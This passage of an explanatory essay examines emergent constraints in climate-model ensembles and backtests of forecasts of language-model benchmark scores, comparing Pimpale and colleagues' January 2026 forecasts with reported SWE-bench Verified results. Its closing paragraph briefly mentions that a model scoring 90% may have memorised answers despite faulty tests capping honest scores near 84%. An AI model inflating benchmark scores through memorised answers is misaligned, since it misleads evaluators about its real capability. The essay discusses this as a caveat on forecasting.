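where $a$ is the correlation between one year's temperature and the next. The size of the fluctuations has cancelled. What remains depends on $k$, which also determines ECS, so part of the correlation follows from the calculation itself. The failed assumption is partly a restatement too, because in this theory $\sigma_Q$ equals $\sqrt2\,k\Psi$. If $\Psi$ hardly varies with ECS, $\sigma_Q$ has to fall as ECS rises. The analysis shows where the theory and the CMIP6 models part ways, but not why. Williamson and colleagues suggest that fast cloud feedbacks may affect $\sigma_Q$, and leave the question to later work.

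Noise in individual runs also affects the correlation. Many of the models have several historical runs, and Williamson and colleagues recalculated the correlation for 1,000 random choices of one run per model. In CMIP5 it varied from 0.14 to 0.82, depending only on which runs they picked, so a forecaster who uses one run from each model can get a convincing constraint or almost none. Noise weakens the relationship in both generations, but something else also changed between them, because the CMIP5 value of 0.66 was typical for its ensemble, while the average correlation over random choices in CMIP6 was only 0.18.

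### Strong relationships from shared simplifications

A relationship can be strong precisely because the models are too simple. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, demonstrated this with two small ensembles. One treats the ocean as a single layer, and the other adds a deep layer that slowly takes up heat:

$$C\frac{dT}{dt}=F-kT-g\,(T-T_d)$$

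Here $F$ is the extra heating from carbon dioxide, $T_d$ is the warming of the deep ocean, and $g$ describes how easily heat passes into it. Setting $g$ to zero gives the single-layer version. Sanderson and colleagues made 50 variants of each version by changing the parameters. In every simulation, heating rises for 140 years, until carbon dioxide has quadrupled, and then stays constant for another 140, apart from random fluctuations.

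Warming by year 70 predicted warming by year 140 in both ensembles. It also predicted warming by year 280 in the single-layer ensemble, but much less well in the ensemble with a deep ocean. Their version of $\Psi$ was a strong predictor in the single-layer ensemble but had little or no correlation with warming by year 280 in the deep-ocean ensemble.

A rough calculation shows how the simplification produces false confidence. Surface warming is about $F/(k+g)$ while the deep ocean is still cold, and the eventual warming is $F/k$. The heating $F$ is 3.5 watts per square metre at year 70 and 7 from year 140 onward. Suppose the planet has warmed by 1.75 °C at year 70. Then $k+g=2$.

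| Assumed structure | $k$ | $g$ | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 2 | 0 | 3.5 °C |
| Deep ocean, weaker uptake | 1.25 | 0.75 | 5.6 °C |
| Deep ocean, stronger uptake | 0.75 | 1.25 | 9.3 °C |

An analyst with only single-layer models would report a narrow interval around 3.5 °C. Leaving out one of those models at a time would confirm the interval, as would more runs. Correcting for noise would not remove the error, which comes from an assumption that all the models share.

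Something similar happened with full climate models when researchers in 2005 looked for predictors of ECS among many versions of a single model with different parameter settings. Sanderson and colleagues report that the relationships were statistically robust within that ensemble but gave inaccurate predictions for the CMIP models. In such an ensemble, the predictor and the response both depend on the same few adjustable parameters, so correlations are easy to find. CMIP models can have the same weakness when they share a simple formula. Many use similar equations for how quickly warmer soils release carbon, and Sanderson and colleagues suspect that this helped produce a very strong CMIP5 constraint on carbon loss from tropical land.

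They even treat a strong relationship as a possible warning that the ensemble lacks diversity. That is a good reason to examine the models' equations, but not to reject a constraint. The snow-albedo relationship is also strong, and according to Williamson and colleagues it has held through three generations of models. Its predictor and response are nearly the same quantity, so a missing process is less likely to affect one and not the other. Sanderson and colleagues consider constraints on past and future warming relatively safe for a similar reason. The work of Armour and colleagues suggests more caution, because although those constraints also relate similar quantities, the simulated ocean warmed in the wrong places in most models of both generations.

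### Backtests of AI forecasts

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of forecasting the benchmark scores of frontier language models from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two of them predict the score directly with an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a measure of general capability and then convert it into a score. That measure is either the first principal component of other benchmark scores or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and choose the better one.

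The test used 38 models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. In an expanding-window test, they fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and then fitted it to the first three and predicted the fourth. The table gives the typical error (the root-mean-square error) for models at the frontier, where 0.1 is 10 percentage points.

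| Intermediate measure | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

In both two-step methods, release date did better than computing power. One reason, according to the theory, is that release dates are exact and so cause no dilution, whereas estimates of computing power contain errors. But release date also captures improvements in training methods, which may matter more. The ranking is uncertain in any case. Even if each figure came from 30 independent errors, its standard error would be about 13% of its value, and 0.082 would be hard to distinguish from 0.095 or 0.105. Pimpale and colleagues warn that they had few frontier models and that some test windows covered only two months.

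A typical error also doesn't measure coverage. Suppose two forecasters both have normal errors with a standard deviation of 9.5 points. One states ranges of ±19 points, which contain the outcome about 95% of the time. The other states ranges of ±5 points, which contain it about 40% of the time, although the two forecasters are equally accurate. The backtest measures accuracy. To test coverage, Pimpale and colleagues would have had to state an interval for each held-out score and count how many intervals contained the actual score.

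### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores for January 2026, roughly a year ahead. They made separate forecasts by level of elicitation, the effort developers put into the software, tools and prompts around a model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their simple agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. For January 2026, they forecast 54% for simple agents and 87% for the best systems.

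By the end of 2025, Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The closest match to the simple agent is a minimal agent from SWE-bench's developers that only lets a model type commands. The best models reached about 74% with it.

| Elicitation | Forecast | Reported by January 2026 | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 54% | about 74% | 20 points too low |
| Best public result | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |

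The error for the best systems is well within the typical backtest error of 9.5 points. The error for simple agents is about twice that size. Part of the error for simple agents may come from a mismatch between the agents compared, because Pimpale and colleagues limited their agent to 50 messages and the minimal agent had different limits.

Noise in the Elo ratings can't explain both errors. Dilution would have flattened both curves and made both forecasts for strong models too low, but one was too high. The larger error was in the gap between the two levels of elicitation. This gap was 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the forecasts implied 33 for January 2026, but the reported figure was only about 7. A likely reason is that developers had begun training models to reason at length and work as agents, so elaborate software around the model added less. Pimpale and colleagues had warned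 that such a change might make their forecasts too low. In the terms used for climate models, this was a discrepancy, because the relationship between general capability and a simple agent's score was different for the new models. More precise ratings of the old models would not have revealed that difference.

Neither January forecast had a stated interval in the main results, so neither can be used to test coverage. Pimpale and colleagues did give 95% intervals for when the best systems would reach certain scores, except on RE-Bench, where they had data only for agents with little elicitation.

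| Benchmark | Score | Central forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | level of human experts | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

These intervals come from a bootstrap, which can't account for a new training method that none of the fitted models used. Three intervals would also be too few to estimate coverage well, even if all of them contained the date. If a method's 95% intervals actually contained the date only 37% of the time, three independent intervals would still all contain it 5% of the time, and these three are not independent.

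The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified also complicate the programming forecast, because they may limit honest scores to about 84%. A score of 90% would fall inside the forecast's interval, but a model that reached it may have memorised some of the answers. The forecast could then predict the score correctly and still overstate the model's programming ability.
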